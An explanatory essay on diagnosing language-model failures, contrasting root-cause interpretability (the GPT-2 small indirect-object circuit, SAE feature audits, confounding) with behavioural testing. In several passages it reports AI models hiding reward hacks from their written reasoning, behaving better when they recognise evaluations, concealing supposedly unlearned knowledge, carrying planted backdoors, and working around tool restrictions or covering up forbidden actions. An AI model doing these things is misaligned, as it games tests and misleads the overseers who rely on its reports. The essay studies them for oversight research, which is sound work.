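# Explaining AI model failures from the inside: root-cause analysis and behavioural evaluation compared

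## What are a symptom, a cause and a root cause in a language model?

A large language model is a neural network that continues a text one piece at a time. A failure is an output that breaks a stated standard, such as a wrong answer or an action that the developer forbade. Researchers can study a failure through behavioural evaluation, which tests the model using only its inputs and outputs, including any reasoning it writes out. They can also examine the numbers that the model computes between input and output, and look for the step that produced the error. This second approach is part of mechanistic interpretability, a branch of AI research that explains a network's outputs in terms of what its parts do and how they interact.

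The choice between these approaches affects how developers repair models. A developer who knows only when a model fails can train it until the failure no longer appears in tests. Those tests don't establish whether the training removed what produced the failure or only suppressed it on the tested inputs. Advocates of internal analysis argue that developers must look inside the model to find out. Sceptics reply that researchers can misread internal signals too. Both sides often use the terms "symptom", "cause" and "root cause" loosely. A small, well-studied model allows stricter definitions once the reader knows its parts.

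### From a prompt to a score for the next word

Most language models are transformers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) described how transformers work in terms that later research on circuits adopted. A transformer first splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and converts each token into a vector, a list of numbers. In GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with about 124 million parameters, each vector has 768 entries.

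Every token position then carries a running vector, called the residual stream. Each layer computes something from this vector and adds the result back in. At any depth, the stream is the sum of the original token vector and everything that earlier layers have added. Elhage and colleagues compare it to a communication channel, since it does no processing of its own and a late layer can use what a much earlier one added.

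Layers come in two kinds. Attention layers move information between positions, through components called attention heads that work in parallel. GPT-2 small has 12 attention layers with 12 heads each, 144 in all. For a given position, a head computes a query and compares it with a key from that position and every earlier one. A better match gives that position a larger weight, and the weights sum to one. A head "attends to" a word when this weight is large. The head adds Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ·W·xⱼ to position i, where xⱼ is the vector at position j, Aᵢⱼ is the weight and W is a fixed matrix. The weights in A determine which positions the head takes information from, and W determines what it passes on. A head that copies words perfectly can therefore still contribute to an error by attending to the wrong word.

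The other kind of layer is the MLP (multi-layer perceptron), which uses a large collection of neurons to transform the vector at each position separately. Elhage and colleagues had much less success in understanding these layers and left them out of most of their analysis.

After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into logits, one score for each token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities, which depend only on the differences between logits. If one token's logit exceeds another's by d, the first token is e^d times as probable.

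A model's activations are the numbers it computes during a run, and they change with every prompt. Its parameters are the fixed numbers that training produced. An explanation of a failure can therefore describe what happened in a run or how training made such a run possible.

### Features, sparse autoencoders and circuits

Explaining an output by the model's parts requires deciding what the parts are. Single neurons are poor candidates. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) reviews evidence that a typical neuron responds to several unrelated things, and that attention heads have the same problem. A leading explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more concepts than it has dimensions by giving each concept a direction in activation space and having only a few active at a time.

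Such a direction is a feature if it stands for something recognisable, such as Texas or text about encryption. This definition is loose. Sharkey and colleagues write that satisfying formal definitions remain elusive, and Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) call their own notion of a feature fuzzy in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*.

The usual tool for finding features is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second, smaller network that researchers train on the language model's activations. Its encoder turns an activation vector into a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero. Its decoder then rebuilds the original vector, approximately, from the nonzero numbers. Training rewards accurate rebuilding and penalises using many entries at once. Each entry is a candidate feature, which people or another language model label by reading the texts on which it is active. *Reading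 Task Failure Off the Activations* (Moghadasi and Ghaderi, 2026) uses an SAE that expands each 768-number activation vector from GPT-2 small into 24,576 features.

An SAE rebuilds activations imperfectly, and sometimes badly. Sharkey and colleagues report a test in which researchers replaced activations in GPT-4 with the output of an SAE with 16 million features. The model then predicted text only as well as one trained with a tenth of GPT-4's computing power. An explanation built from an SAE's features leaves out whatever the SAE loses, which may include the cause of a failure.

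A circuit is a subset of a model's components and connections that researchers propose as the mechanism of one behaviour. The components may be features. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, a 2024 Anthropic model, to complete a sentence with the capital of the state containing Dallas, and it correctly answered "Austin". Their analysis suggested that features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for "capital" to promote "Austin". When they suppressed the Texas features and activated California ones instead, the model answered "Sacramento". The components may also be whole attention heads, as in the best-known circuit.

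### The standard test case

The natural next word after "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" is "Mary". Researchers call the task of predicting it indirect object identification, because Mary is the indirect object of the second clause. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small performs this task in *Interpretability in the Wild*. Across 100,000 such prompts, the model gave the right name a higher logit than the wrong one 99.3% of the time. The average difference was 3.56, and a difference of that size makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one.

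A simple rule solves the task: list the names, drop the one that occurs twice, and output the one left. Wang and colleagues proposed that 26 attention heads carry out this rule, and sorted them into seven classes.

| Class of heads | Number | Role in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token | 2 | Copy information about the first "John" to the word after it |
| Duplicate token | 3 | At the second "John", attend to the first and mark the repetition |
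| Induction | 4 | At the second "John", detect the same repetition through the word after the first |
| S-inhibition | 4 | At the last word, take this information from the second "John" and lower the name movers' attention to "John" |
| Name mover | 3 | At the last word, attend to "Mary" and raise its logit |
| Negative name mover | 2 | Lower the logit of the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover | 8 | Copy the right name if the name movers are missing |

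The "S" in S-inhibition stands for "subject". These four heads pass on two signals, one for which name to avoid and one for where that name first appeared. The position signal has more than twice the effect of the identity signal.

Wang and colleagues expected the model to fail when they removed all three name movers at once, but the logit difference fell by only 5% because other heads, called backup heads, took over the copying. The researchers suspect that these heads developed because of dropout, a training technique that randomly disables parts of a network and so favours redundancy, but they did not test this.

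The circuit retained 87% of the full model's logit difference when the researchers replaced all other heads with average values. It did worse on a harder test, in which they searched for sets of heads whose removal would make the circuit and the full model diverge. Some sets produced a gap of up to 3.09, nearly as large as the full model's original logit difference, so some of what the model does on this task lies outside the 26 heads. The study also did not explain the MLP layers, although the model cannot do the task when all MLP layers after the first are removed.

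This was the most detailed account of a natural behaviour in a language model at the time, and it became the field's standard test case. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, still measure newer methods alongside it. It is familiar enough that an answer from GPT-5, which *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) reprints, describes its main groups of heads correctly while crediting the work to Anthropic. (Most of the researchers were at Redwood Research.)

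The example is also dated, since GPT-2 small is orders of magnitude smaller than current models. The circuit shows only how that one model does the task. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) describes how Mamba, a language model with a different architecture, gets the same answers by shifting each name one position forward and doing the key operations in a single layer. Wang and colleagues compare their case to a model organism in biology, a species studied closely because it is convenient. Their case is useful for defining terms for the same reason.

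### One wrong answer

Since GPT-2 small rarely fails on ordinary prompts of this kind, Wang and colleagues used their circuit to construct harder ones. If the model identifies the subject by its repetition, repeating the other name too should disrupt the calculation. They inserted the sentence "Mary had a good day" between the trip to the store and the gift. The model scored "John" above "Mary" on 23.4% of these prompts, compared with 0.7% of ordinary ones. Suppose it scores "John" higher on one of these harder prompts.

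The symptom is the failure as seen from outside, here "John" where "Mary" was right, together with the conditions under which it happens. What counts as a failure depends on the scoring. Wang and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues checked only which of the two names the model gave the higher probability. Zhang and colleagues found 225 errors in 26,000 ordinary prompts, just under 1%. Moghadasi and Ghaderi instead let GPT-2 small write and required its first word to be the right name. It failed on 61 of 300 prompts, about 20%. Only their rule counts a continuation such as "the" as a failure, but their prompts differed as well, so scoring may not explain the whole gap.

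A property of the input triggers the error. An extra sentence makes the prompt longer and separates the names from the question, and either change could have caused the error. Wang and colleagues therefore ran a control in which the extra sentence mentioned John instead of Mary. The error rate was 0.4%, lower than on ordinary prompts. This result, obtained without looking inside the model, points to the second mention of Mary as the trigger.

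The internal cause is a signal or component inside the model that, if changed, would have changed the wrong output. The S-inhibition heads' signal is a candidate here. On these prompts the heads attend to the second "Mary" as well as to the second "John", so they may be steering the name movers away from the right answer. This is still a hypothesis, because Wang and colleagues observed only the attention and did not correct the signal on these prompts to see whether the model would then answer "Mary". They also say that they do not fully understand the mechanism.

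The origin in training is why the model has parameters that behave this way. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, followed the same task through the training of Pythia, a family of small open models. The skill appeared abruptly. One head they examined placed significant weight on "John" just before this change and most of its weight on "Mary" just after. They could bring out the skill early by copying the later attention patterns of a few heads into the earlier version of the model. The timing depends on the random numbers with which training starts, and in models around the size of GPT-2 small the skill often never appears.

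This matters for diagnosing errors because a model that never acquired the skill may also answer "John" to the sentence about Mary's good day. Its symptom would match GPT-2 small's, but it would lack the mechanism, while GPT-2 small has a mechanism that the input misdirects. More training on the task might help the model that lacks the mechanism and leave GPT-2 small unchanged. None of these studies traces GPT-2 small's error to its training.

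### Necessary, sufficient and root causes

Here, calling something a cause means making a claim about what would have happened otherwise. We can state such a claim in two ways, and experiments that support one may not support the other.

A cause is necessary for a failure if the failure would not have occurred without it. Suppose the model wrongly answers "John", but answers "Mary" when a researcher resets the S-inhibition signal to its normal value. The abnormal signal was then necessary for that error.

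A cause is sufficient for a failure if adding it to a run that would have gone right makes the run go wrong. Wang and colleagues ran ordinary prompts but replaced the output of the S-inhibition heads with the output those heads produce on sentences in which Mary is the giver. The average logit difference went from 3.55 to −3.16, so "John" became the favoured answer by roughly the margin that "Mary" had before.

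The replacement in the second example is called activation patching, one of several methods for intervening on a model while it runs. The result shows that a wrong signal from these heads is enough to produce the error when the rest of the model works normally, but not that natural errors arise this way.

When a model has redundant parts, a cause can be sufficient for an error without being necessary. Wang and colleagues give the example of a model with two identical circuits in parallel, either of which is enough to produce the output. If both wrongly produce "John", a researcher who disables them one at a time will see no change and may conclude that neither matters, even though the pair is the internal cause. The backup name movers show that real models contain this kind of redundancy, at least for right answers. In principle, a cause can also be necessary without being sufficient, as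 when an error occurs only if two signals are present together.

Both notions concern a single failure, or an average over similar ones. A root cause is a cause whose removal would stop the whole class of failures from recurring. The term comes from engineering, where investigators use it for what they must change to prevent the next accident. Deleting the sentence about Mary's good day, or resetting the S-inhibition signal in one run, fixes one failure but leaves the model just as likely to fail on the next prompt. Changing the parameters so that the model tracks which mention of a name is the subject might remove the root cause of errors with repeated names. The same change might not reduce the 0.7% error rate on ordinary prompts, so whether something counts as a root cause depends on which failures belong to the class.

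Tracing a mechanism back to its training data doesn't guarantee finding a root cause either. Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, estimated which training texts contributed most to the formation of induction heads, one of the classes in the table above. Many of these texts were highly repetitive, such as LaTeX and XML code. When the researchers retrained Pythia models without the most influential texts, at most a tenth of the total, the heads formed late or weakly. Leaving out random texts made almost no difference. By the end of training, though, the heads were about as strong as in models that had seen the influential texts more often than usual. Chen and colleagues conclude that the heads depend on the training data as a whole. If such a head caused an error, removing the influential texts would have delayed the error without preventing it.

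Anyone who can query a model can establish a symptom and its trigger, and they can be more certain of both after trying more prompts of more kinds. Behaviour can suggest an internal cause, but confirming one requires changing something inside the model. Confirming that a failure originated in training requires retraining, whose effects may show in the outputs, the internal components or both. Even when researchers find a claimed root cause inside a model, they still need to test the model's behaviour, because only further outputs can show whether the failures have stopped. Internal evidence is often unavailable. Lindsey and colleagues say that their method gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they treat its findings as hypotheses until an intervention supports them.

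## What can tests of behaviour establish, and what is the case for looking inside?

Developers learn most of what they know about their models' failures from behavioural evaluation. It measures what users will encounter, and its methods range from counting failures to experiments that isolate what in a prompt causes them. To justify looking inside a model, researchers have to show what those experiments miss.

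### From scores to experiments

The simplest behavioural result is a benchmark score, the share of a fixed set of tasks on which a model succeeds or fails. If a model fails on a share p of n tasks, the standard error of that share is √(p(1−p)/n). GPT-2 small failed on 61 of Moghadasi and Ghaderi's 300 prompts, so p was about 0.20 and the standard error about 0.023. Its failure rate on prompts of that kind probably lies between 16% and 25%. Even after n tests without a failure, the true rate could be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. A model that passes 1,000 tests may therefore fail in up to 0.3% of uses, or up to 3,000 times a day in a product used a million times daily. Both calculations assume that the tests resemble real use and that the model behaves the same way in testing as in use.

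A score also does not distinguish between kinds of failure. AgentBench, a 2023 benchmark for language models that act as agents, goes further by recording how each attempt ended. The model issues commands over many turns to an environment such as a database or an online shop. An attempt ends in an invalid format if the model does not follow the instructions for writing a command, and in an invalid action if it writes the command properly but the environment does not allow it. An attempt exceeds the task limit if the model uses up its turns, often by repeating itself, and the context limit if the exchange becomes longer than the model can take in.

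Such categories help developers choose a repair. A developer who sees mostly invalid formats can rewrite the instructions or force the output into the right format. Neither change would help a model that writes correctly formatted commands but runs out of turns. However, two attempts may exceed the task limit for different reasons. One model may have lost track of what it had already tried, and another may have followed a bad plan to the end.

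Newer models fail in ways that AgentBench's headings would miss, because the commands are valid and the fault lies in using them. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) sorts cases involving its Claude models into four categories:

- exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website
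- working around a restriction to reach data behind a token or a fee
- using URL shorteners to get around the limits of a tool for fetching web pages

Anthropic reports that these cases had minimal real-world impact. The last two categories both involve getting around a restriction. They may share a cause, such as training that rewarded finishing a task by any means, but sorting the cases can't show whether they do.

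Testers change one element of a prompt and keep the rest constant to find out what triggers a failure. In *Inference-Time-Compute*, Chua and Evans (2025) added cues such as "A Stanford Professor thinks the answer is D" to questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark. The models sometimes switched their answer to D. The effect of the cue on one question is P(D | question with cue) − P(D | question without cue), and a tester can average this difference over many questions.

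Comparing a model's answers to two versions of a question is a real experiment, and in one respect a better one than a medical trial. The tester can run the same model, with the same parameters, on both versions, and can repeat the runs until the randomness in the model's word choices averages out. Medical trials compare groups of different people because a doctor cannot both give a patient a drug and withhold it at the same time.

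The result establishes a causal claim about inputs, that adding the cue changed the answer. It doesn't establish which property of the cue mattered, since the added sentence contains an authority, an opinion and the letter D. A tester could replace the professor with a stranger, or have the professor mention D without endorsing it, and see whether the effect shrinks. Wang and colleagues' extra sentence about John was a control of this kind.

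Behavioural experiments can also show that a model's explanation of its answer is incomplete. Chua and Evans checked whether the model's written reasoning, or chain of thought, mentions the cue in cases where the cue changed the answer. If it doesn't, the tester knows that the reasoning omits something that affected the answer, without having to examine the model's activations.

Advocates of internal analysis sometimes overlook how much behavioural tests can establish. In *Interpretability as Alignment*, Sengupta, Seth and Sankarapu (2025) compare mechanistic interpretability with three other approaches to making models behave as intended, including red teaming, in which testers try to provoke failures. They credit only interpretability with causal understanding. But a red team that varies its prompts one element at a time learns what causes the failures it provokes, though not which steps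 inside the model lead from the prompt to the failure.

Advocates give four reasons why those steps matter. Different mechanisms can produce the same symptom. Knowing the mechanism lets researchers predict how the model will behave on untested inputs, and it shows developers what to repair. Finally, a model can appear to behave correctly while the cause of its failures persists.

### One symptom can have several mechanisms

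The same wrong answer can have different internal causes. A model may wrongly output the name "John" because it never learned to track names, but GPT-2 small, which did learn to track them, can make the same error. On a multiple-choice test, a model may give the wrong letter because it selected the wrong option, or because it selected the right one and then failed to produce its letter.

Researchers at Anthropic examined a related case in Claude Haiku. When told at the start of a conversation to play a preschooler, the model declines to answer a hard maths question, though it will still give the square root of 25. The researchers found that features related to preschool and a feature related to problems that cannot easily be solved both feed the same "unknown answer" response. The difficulty feature is also active when the model plays a graduate student, so it does not produce the refusal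 by itself.

A sceptic can answer that testers could have found both influences by changing the prompt, since the response changes if the preschooler is replaced with a graduate student or the hard question with an easy one. More generally, if two mechanisms differ in a way that will ever matter to a user, some input must produce different outputs under each, and testers can look for that input. Psychologists have long used well-chosen tasks to decide between theories of memory in this way.

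Behavioural tests can reveal a failure only if they include an input that causes it. A backdoor, for example, is a behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a particular trigger, which might be any phrase, so ordinary tests will include it only by luck. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, studied models to which researchers had deliberately given backdoors and other unwanted behaviours. They compared each neuron in the altered model with the same neuron in the original, and report that this helped an auditor find the hidden behaviours. Some of their methods use only the model's parameters, so the auditor does not need to guess the trigger. The comparison requires a copy of the original model, which an outside auditor may not have.

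The premise is sound, but it supports only the modest claim that looking inside can shorten a search that behavioural testers could complete in principle but might never complete in practice. The same problem affects internal evidence. Sengupta and colleagues cite work suggesting that one behaviour may have several valid mechanistic explanations, so a researcher who looks inside the model may still be left with more than one candidate.

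### A mechanism allows predictions about untested inputs

Test results support conclusions about inputs like the ones tested. Someone who knows what a model computes should be able to go further and predict where the computation will go wrong. Wang and colleagues did this on a small scale when they used their circuit to design prompts on which GPT-2 small would make more errors. Their result also shows the limits of such predictions, since the model still got more than three-quarters of those prompts right.

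*The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), a guest essay in AI Frontiers, argues that explanations short enough for people to grasp will fail where predictions matter most. On this view, much of a model's complexity serves unusual cases that no simple rule covers, and risks often arise in those cases. The essay gives two examples. In 2021, researchers found a clear pattern in the sentences that most strongly activated one neuron of the language model BERT, but the pattern vanished when they tried another dataset. In 2023, DeepMind researchers spent months identifying the components that Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, used for one task. Those components explained the model's behaviour less well when the task's format changed slightly.

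Google DeepMind's interpretability team reports a similar disappointment in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025). The team had predicted that classifiers built on a few SAE features would hold up better on unfamiliar data because people could interpret them, but the classifiers mostly did not.

These cases count against particular explanations more than against the idea that a mechanism supports predictions. The BERT researchers had a pattern from one dataset, and the Chinchilla researchers had part of a mechanism. A more careful researcher would state the set of inputs on which an explanation should hold, then search that set for inputs where either the failure or the mechanism occurs without the other. An explanation that survives a thorough search supports predictions within the set. Outside it, where the danger is greatest according to AI Frontiers,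 the explanation is useful for little more than deciding what to test next.

### A mechanism shows what to repair

Failures that look alike can need different repairs, as the two explanations for a wrong name suggest. Sengupta and colleagues expect developers to be able to edit the mechanism behind an unwanted behaviour, for instance by disabling an attention head, and so suppress that behaviour while preserving the others.

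Developers rarely work this way today. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026) argues that they should, but concedes that alignment still relies on further training and the choice of data. It also faults current methods for finding circuits because they yield statements such as "layers 7 and 9 interact together". Developers can't tell from such a statement what to change.

Critics add that a developer can fix a failure without knowing its mechanism, for example by training the model on corrected examples and testing it again. An AI Frontiers essay recommends representation engineering, in which researchers find a pattern of activity across many neurons that goes with a trait such as honesty, and then strengthen or weaken it. The essay credits this method with making models more honest and more resistant to attacks without explaining how their parts interact. Representation engineering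 still involves looking inside the model, however. The essay objects to explaining models piece by piece from the bottom up, so it doesn't support relying on behaviour alone.

Advocates can reply that repair without understanding is trial and error, and that the developer checks the result with the same kind of test that guided the repair. They can also make the weaker claim, found in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, that even partial insights can rule out hypotheses and guide the design of a solution. If an internal experiment showed that GPT-2 small detects repeated names in the prompts it gets wrong, a developer could skip training meant to teach it that skill. Researchers don't need to find the complete mechanism to get this benefit, but the part they find must be correct.

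### Behaviour can look clean while the cause persists

This premise carries the most weight, because if it holds, more tests of the same kind will only increase a developer's misplaced confidence.

Google published an example in October 2026. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for reward hacking to the model's written reasoning. Reward hacks are shortcuts that earn a high score in training without doing the task as intended. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During training, terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent, while signs of hacking in the model's solutions increased by 26%. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where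 the training process had no access to the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the drop in mentions.

If hacks rose by 26%, as the signs of hacking did, the number of unmentioned hacks roughly quadrupled. Anyone who judged the model by its vocabulary would have thought it had improved a lot when it had got worse. Dragan and Popa cite this episode as one reason Google does not penalise what models write in their reasoning.

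This result is weaker evidence for looking inside. Google detected the unmentioned hacks from characteristics of the model's solutions, which are outputs, so one kind of behavioural evidence corrected another without anyone having to examine activations. Even at the end of training, the model mentioned nearly two-thirds of its hacks. The run was also small and not part of any production model, so the figures may not carry over to larger runs.

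Shone and Dunlap's work on unlearning fits the premise better. Unlearning is training meant to make a model forget hazardous knowledge, and developers usually check it by asking the model questions on that subject. Shone and Dunlap examined publicly available models trained to forget hazardous cybersecurity knowledge. The models answered fewer questions correctly, but most of the methods appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it, in some cases through a mechanism resembling a backdoor. A behavioural tester might still recover the knowledge with the right prompt, but would first have to suspect it was there.

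A model can also pass behavioural tests because it acts differently when it recognises a test. Nanda and colleagues describe an example from Anthropic's testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release in 2025. The rate of misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing tests had unexpectedly dropped to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising evaluations, and chose the most ethical action when it recognised one. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction associated with this recognition from the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8%. Running more tests from the same set would have tightened the 3/n limit on the failure rate, but the limit would still have been wrong about the model's behaviour outside tests.

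The 8% figure needs care because subtracting a direction can itself cause misbehaviour by disturbing the model in other ways. Researchers can check for this by subtracting unrelated directions of the same strength. With that reservation, the Sonnet 4.5 case is the best support for the premise, because an internal intervention exposed a problem that the standard tests had missed.

Models have since come to recognise tests very often. The AI Security Institute (AISI) is a British government body that examines models before release. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that, in AISI's tests, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation. A model can suspect a test and still act as it would elsewhere, so this figure does not show that the results were misleading. But such frequent suspicion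 makes the results harder to check, because the natural check is to compare runs with and without the suspicion, and only 4% were without it. Testers also need to know how often the model has the same suspicion in ordinary use. If the suspicion is nearly as common there, the model's behaviour in tests may represent its usual behaviour quite well.

Defenders of behavioural methods can answer that testers should build more realistic tests and keep reading what models write. Dhoot's *CoT monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks* offers some support for this. Dhoot gave hints to 11 models from six families and measured how often they followed a hint without acknowledging it. The rate was well above the baseline for simple hints but stayed near it for complex hints, which a model could use only by doing some computation. When a model has to work through a problem in writing, people can read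 its reasoning, and most of the plans that developers fear would take some working out.

However, models differ in how much of their reasoning they must write out. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. He adds that OpenAI found the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra less monitorable than that of its earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report behind the AISI's post, conclude that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than they had anticipated. Dhoot's result may therefore apply to fewer tasks with each new generation of models.

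These findings give developers good reason to want evidence beyond what a model says and does in tests. They don't show whether internal methods are reliable enough to provide it, and the people who develop those methods disagree about how much to expect from them.

### Where the laboratories and their critics stand

Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim mainly for a full account of how neural networks work, broken down into components and their interactions. Lindsey writes that over the past year the team has turned to research that it expects to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Its priorities now include finding the root causes of unwanted behaviour and monitoring for misalignment that models do not put into words. The reasons include recent incidents in which Claude and other systems attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions.

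Lindsey says that investigations of such incidents often depend on what the model was "thinking" when it acted, or on which factors in the context drove its decisions. He calls both natural questions for interpretability. But an investigator can answer much of the second question by changing the prompt in controlled ways, and so may need internal evidence only for the first question and whatever remains of the second.

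Google DeepMind's team had changed course a year earlier, to an approach that Nanda and colleagues call "pragmatic interpretability". They choose a problem that matters for safety, then find a proxy task that objectively measures their progress on it. They try the simplest methods first, such as prompting the model differently and reading its reasoning, so they often start with behavioural evaluation. Their main regret is that they spent much of 2024 improving how accurately SAEs rebuild activations, and learned little about whether SAEs were useful until they tried them on practical tasks.

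The team led by Nanda uses the Sonnet 4.5 case as its motivating example, and *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) reports that simple steering worked better there than more complex methods. Nanda told Robert Wiblin in an interview that the field's most ambitious vision is probably dead. The team does not want others to abandon that vision, and says it cannot rule out that the vision would work with more time and investment.

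Some researchers think this gives up too much. *The pragmatic interpretability trap*, a short online critique, argues that comparing interpretability on practical tasks with behavioural methods that take fewer resources favours work that improves a metric over work that produces understanding. The criticism has some force for root-cause analysis, because steering made Sonnet 4.5's hidden misbehaviour visible but did not explain why the model misbehaved.

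Others want the field to aim for debugging in the engineer's sense. A researcher would trace a failure to a mechanism, change that mechanism, and prove that the change removes the failure on a defined set of inputs without breaking anything else there. This is a stricter standard than either laboratory has adopted, because a proof covers every input in the set rather than just a sample. It offers no guarantee outside the set, and it is compatible with an output having several overlapping causes. The standard attention layers of transformers are a major obstacle because existing tools for proving things about programs handle them poorly.

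An AI Frontiers essay rejects the mechanistic programme more thoroughly. It compares language models to the weather, which meteorologists forecast without tracing individual molecules. A leading model's parameters fill terabytes, and the essay doubts that anyone could condense them into a paragraph a person can grasp, because a much smaller model should then have been able to do the same work. It also calls the returns on a decade of effort in the field "roughly nonexistent", citing, among other examples, SAEs, which did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in users' messages.

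That verdict dates from May 2025, before Anthropic used steering to expose Sonnet 4.5's behaviour. In the essay's defence, steering along one direction resembles the top-down methods it recommends. The argument about compression is less persuasive for single failures. Explaining one error doesn't require condensing a whole model, just as an engineer can trace a crash to a cracked bolt without describing every part of the aircraft. The comparison holds only if the error depends on a small part of the model. Researchers needed months to find even a partial explanation of how Chinchilla does one task, and the 26 heads identified in GPT-2 small did not account for everything the model does with two names.

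## Why is a feature that is active during failures not thereby their cause?

Researchers looking for the internal cause of a failure usually start by running the model on many prompts, recording its activations, and looking for features that differ between failed and successful runs. Such features correlate with failure, whether or not they cause it. *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?* (2026) does this with models that control robots, searching 2,048 SAE features from 500 recorded attempts for patterns that accompany success or failure.

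Moghadasi and Ghaderi did the same for GPT-2 small in May 2026. Their audit is a good example because they found a very strong correlate, wrote down a causal hypothesis about it, and then tested the hypothesis.

### The strongest correlate

A program produced the audit's 300 prompts by filling four sentence templates with random names, a place and one of eight objects, such as "a drink" or "the keys". GPT-2 small gave the right name on 239 prompts (79.7%) and failed on 61. For each prompt, the researchers recorded the residual stream at the input to layer 8, converted it into 24,576 SAE features, and averaged each feature over the last three tokens.

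They measured the gap between failures and successes with Cohen's d:

d = (mean on failures − mean on successes) / s

Here s is the pooled standard deviation, which measures how much the feature varies within the two groups. Dividing by s makes features on different scales comparable, and by convention a d of 0.8 is large. The top feature, number 17,491, averaged 10.285 on failures and 0.182 on successes. Its s was about 3.45, so its d was 2.93. Its label, which a language model wrote, refers to cryptographic keys.

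A search through thousands of features will turn up some differences by luck. Researchers usually call a difference significant if its p-value, the probability that chance alone would produce a gap at least as large, is below 5%. By that standard, 24,576 features with no relation to failure would still yield about 1,229 "significant" ones. Moghadasi and Ghaderi therefore used the Holm correction, which ranks the features by p-value. The smallest p-value must be below 0.05/24,576, or about two in a million, the next below 0.05/24,575, and so on until one misses its threshold. This keeps the probability of even one false alarm in the whole search at 5% or less, and 146 features still passed.

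Chance is therefore a poor explanation for the top feature, but the correction does not address other explanations. The researchers first supposed that the feature caused the failures. They thought that GPT-2 small has a direction for cryptographic keys, that the phrase "the keys" activates it by accident, and that this activation interferes with the calculation that picks the right name. The label and the statistics were both consistent with this explanation.

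### One word behind both

The researchers then sorted the prompts by object:

| Object in the prompt | Failed | Succeeded | Total | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "the keys" | 42 | 3 | 45 | 93.3% |
| any of the other seven | 19 | 236 | 255 | 7.5% |

The odds of failure are 42 to 3 in the first row and 19 to 236 in the second, which gives an odds ratio of (42 × 236)/(3 × 19), or about 174. Failure was about 12.5 times as frequent with "the keys", though the odds ratio is easily misread as meaning 174 times. The difference is far too large to be due to chance.

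The program chose each prompt's object at random, so this comparison is in effect a randomised experiment, and it shows that the choice of object changes the failure rate. But nobody randomised the activity of feature 17,491. The feature was active when "keys" was in the prompt and almost inactive otherwise. In a prompt that ends "gave the keys to", the three tokens the researchers averaged over include "keys" itself.

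The word is therefore a potential confounder, a common cause that makes two things occur together even if neither affects the other. Low air pressure makes a barometer fall and also brings storms, so a falling barometer predicts a storm, but holding up its needle won't prevent one. In the audit, if the word both activates the feature and causes the failure, that is enough to produce the correlation between them. The same correlation would appear if the word activated the feature and the feature then caused the failure, and running more prompts of the same kind would not show which is happening.

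The feature closely follows the word. It was active on 42 failures and 3 successes, the same counts as in the table's first row. Its average strength when active was about 14.9 on the failures (10.285 × 61/42) and 14.5 on the successes (0.182 × 239/3). So among prompts with "the keys", the feature was about as strong when the model succeeded as when it failed, although three successes are too few to prove much. A variable set to 1 for prompts with "the keys" and 0 for all others would have a d of about 2.9, so the feature's high score reflects little more than the presence of one word.

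The standard remedy for confounding is to compare cases that match on the confounding factor. When Moghadasi and Ghaderi repeated the search on the 255 prompts without "the keys", only 5 features passed the correction, and the largest d fell to about 1.40. Fewer features passed partly because only 19 failures remained, which makes any real difference harder to detect.

A confounder can also make a feature look helpful. Feature 10,036, whose label concerns granting or offering things, was more active on successes (d = −1.01). The researchers saw this as slight support for the known circuit, because the task is about giving. But most failures involve "the keys", so any feature that responds weakly to that phrase will look like a sign of success. The feature did not pass the correction once the researchers set the "keys" prompts aside.

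### Three controls

Moghadasi and Ghaderi put their causal story through three controls. Only one of them tests causation.

They ablated that feature by subtracting its contribution from the residual stream at every token of the 45 "keys" prompts, and had the model answer again. If the feature had caused the failures, accuracy should have risen towards the 92.5% that the model reached on the other prompts. Instead it fell from 6.7% to 4.4%, or from three right answers to two. A change of one prompt is too small to suggest that the feature was helping, but the result is hard to reconcile with the feature alone having caused most of the 42 failures.

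The researchers leave three possibilities open. The model may already have gone wrong before layer 8, in which case the feature only detects the word. Several features may share the causal role, so removing one makes no difference. The right place to intervene may also be an earlier layer, which is compatible with the first possibility.

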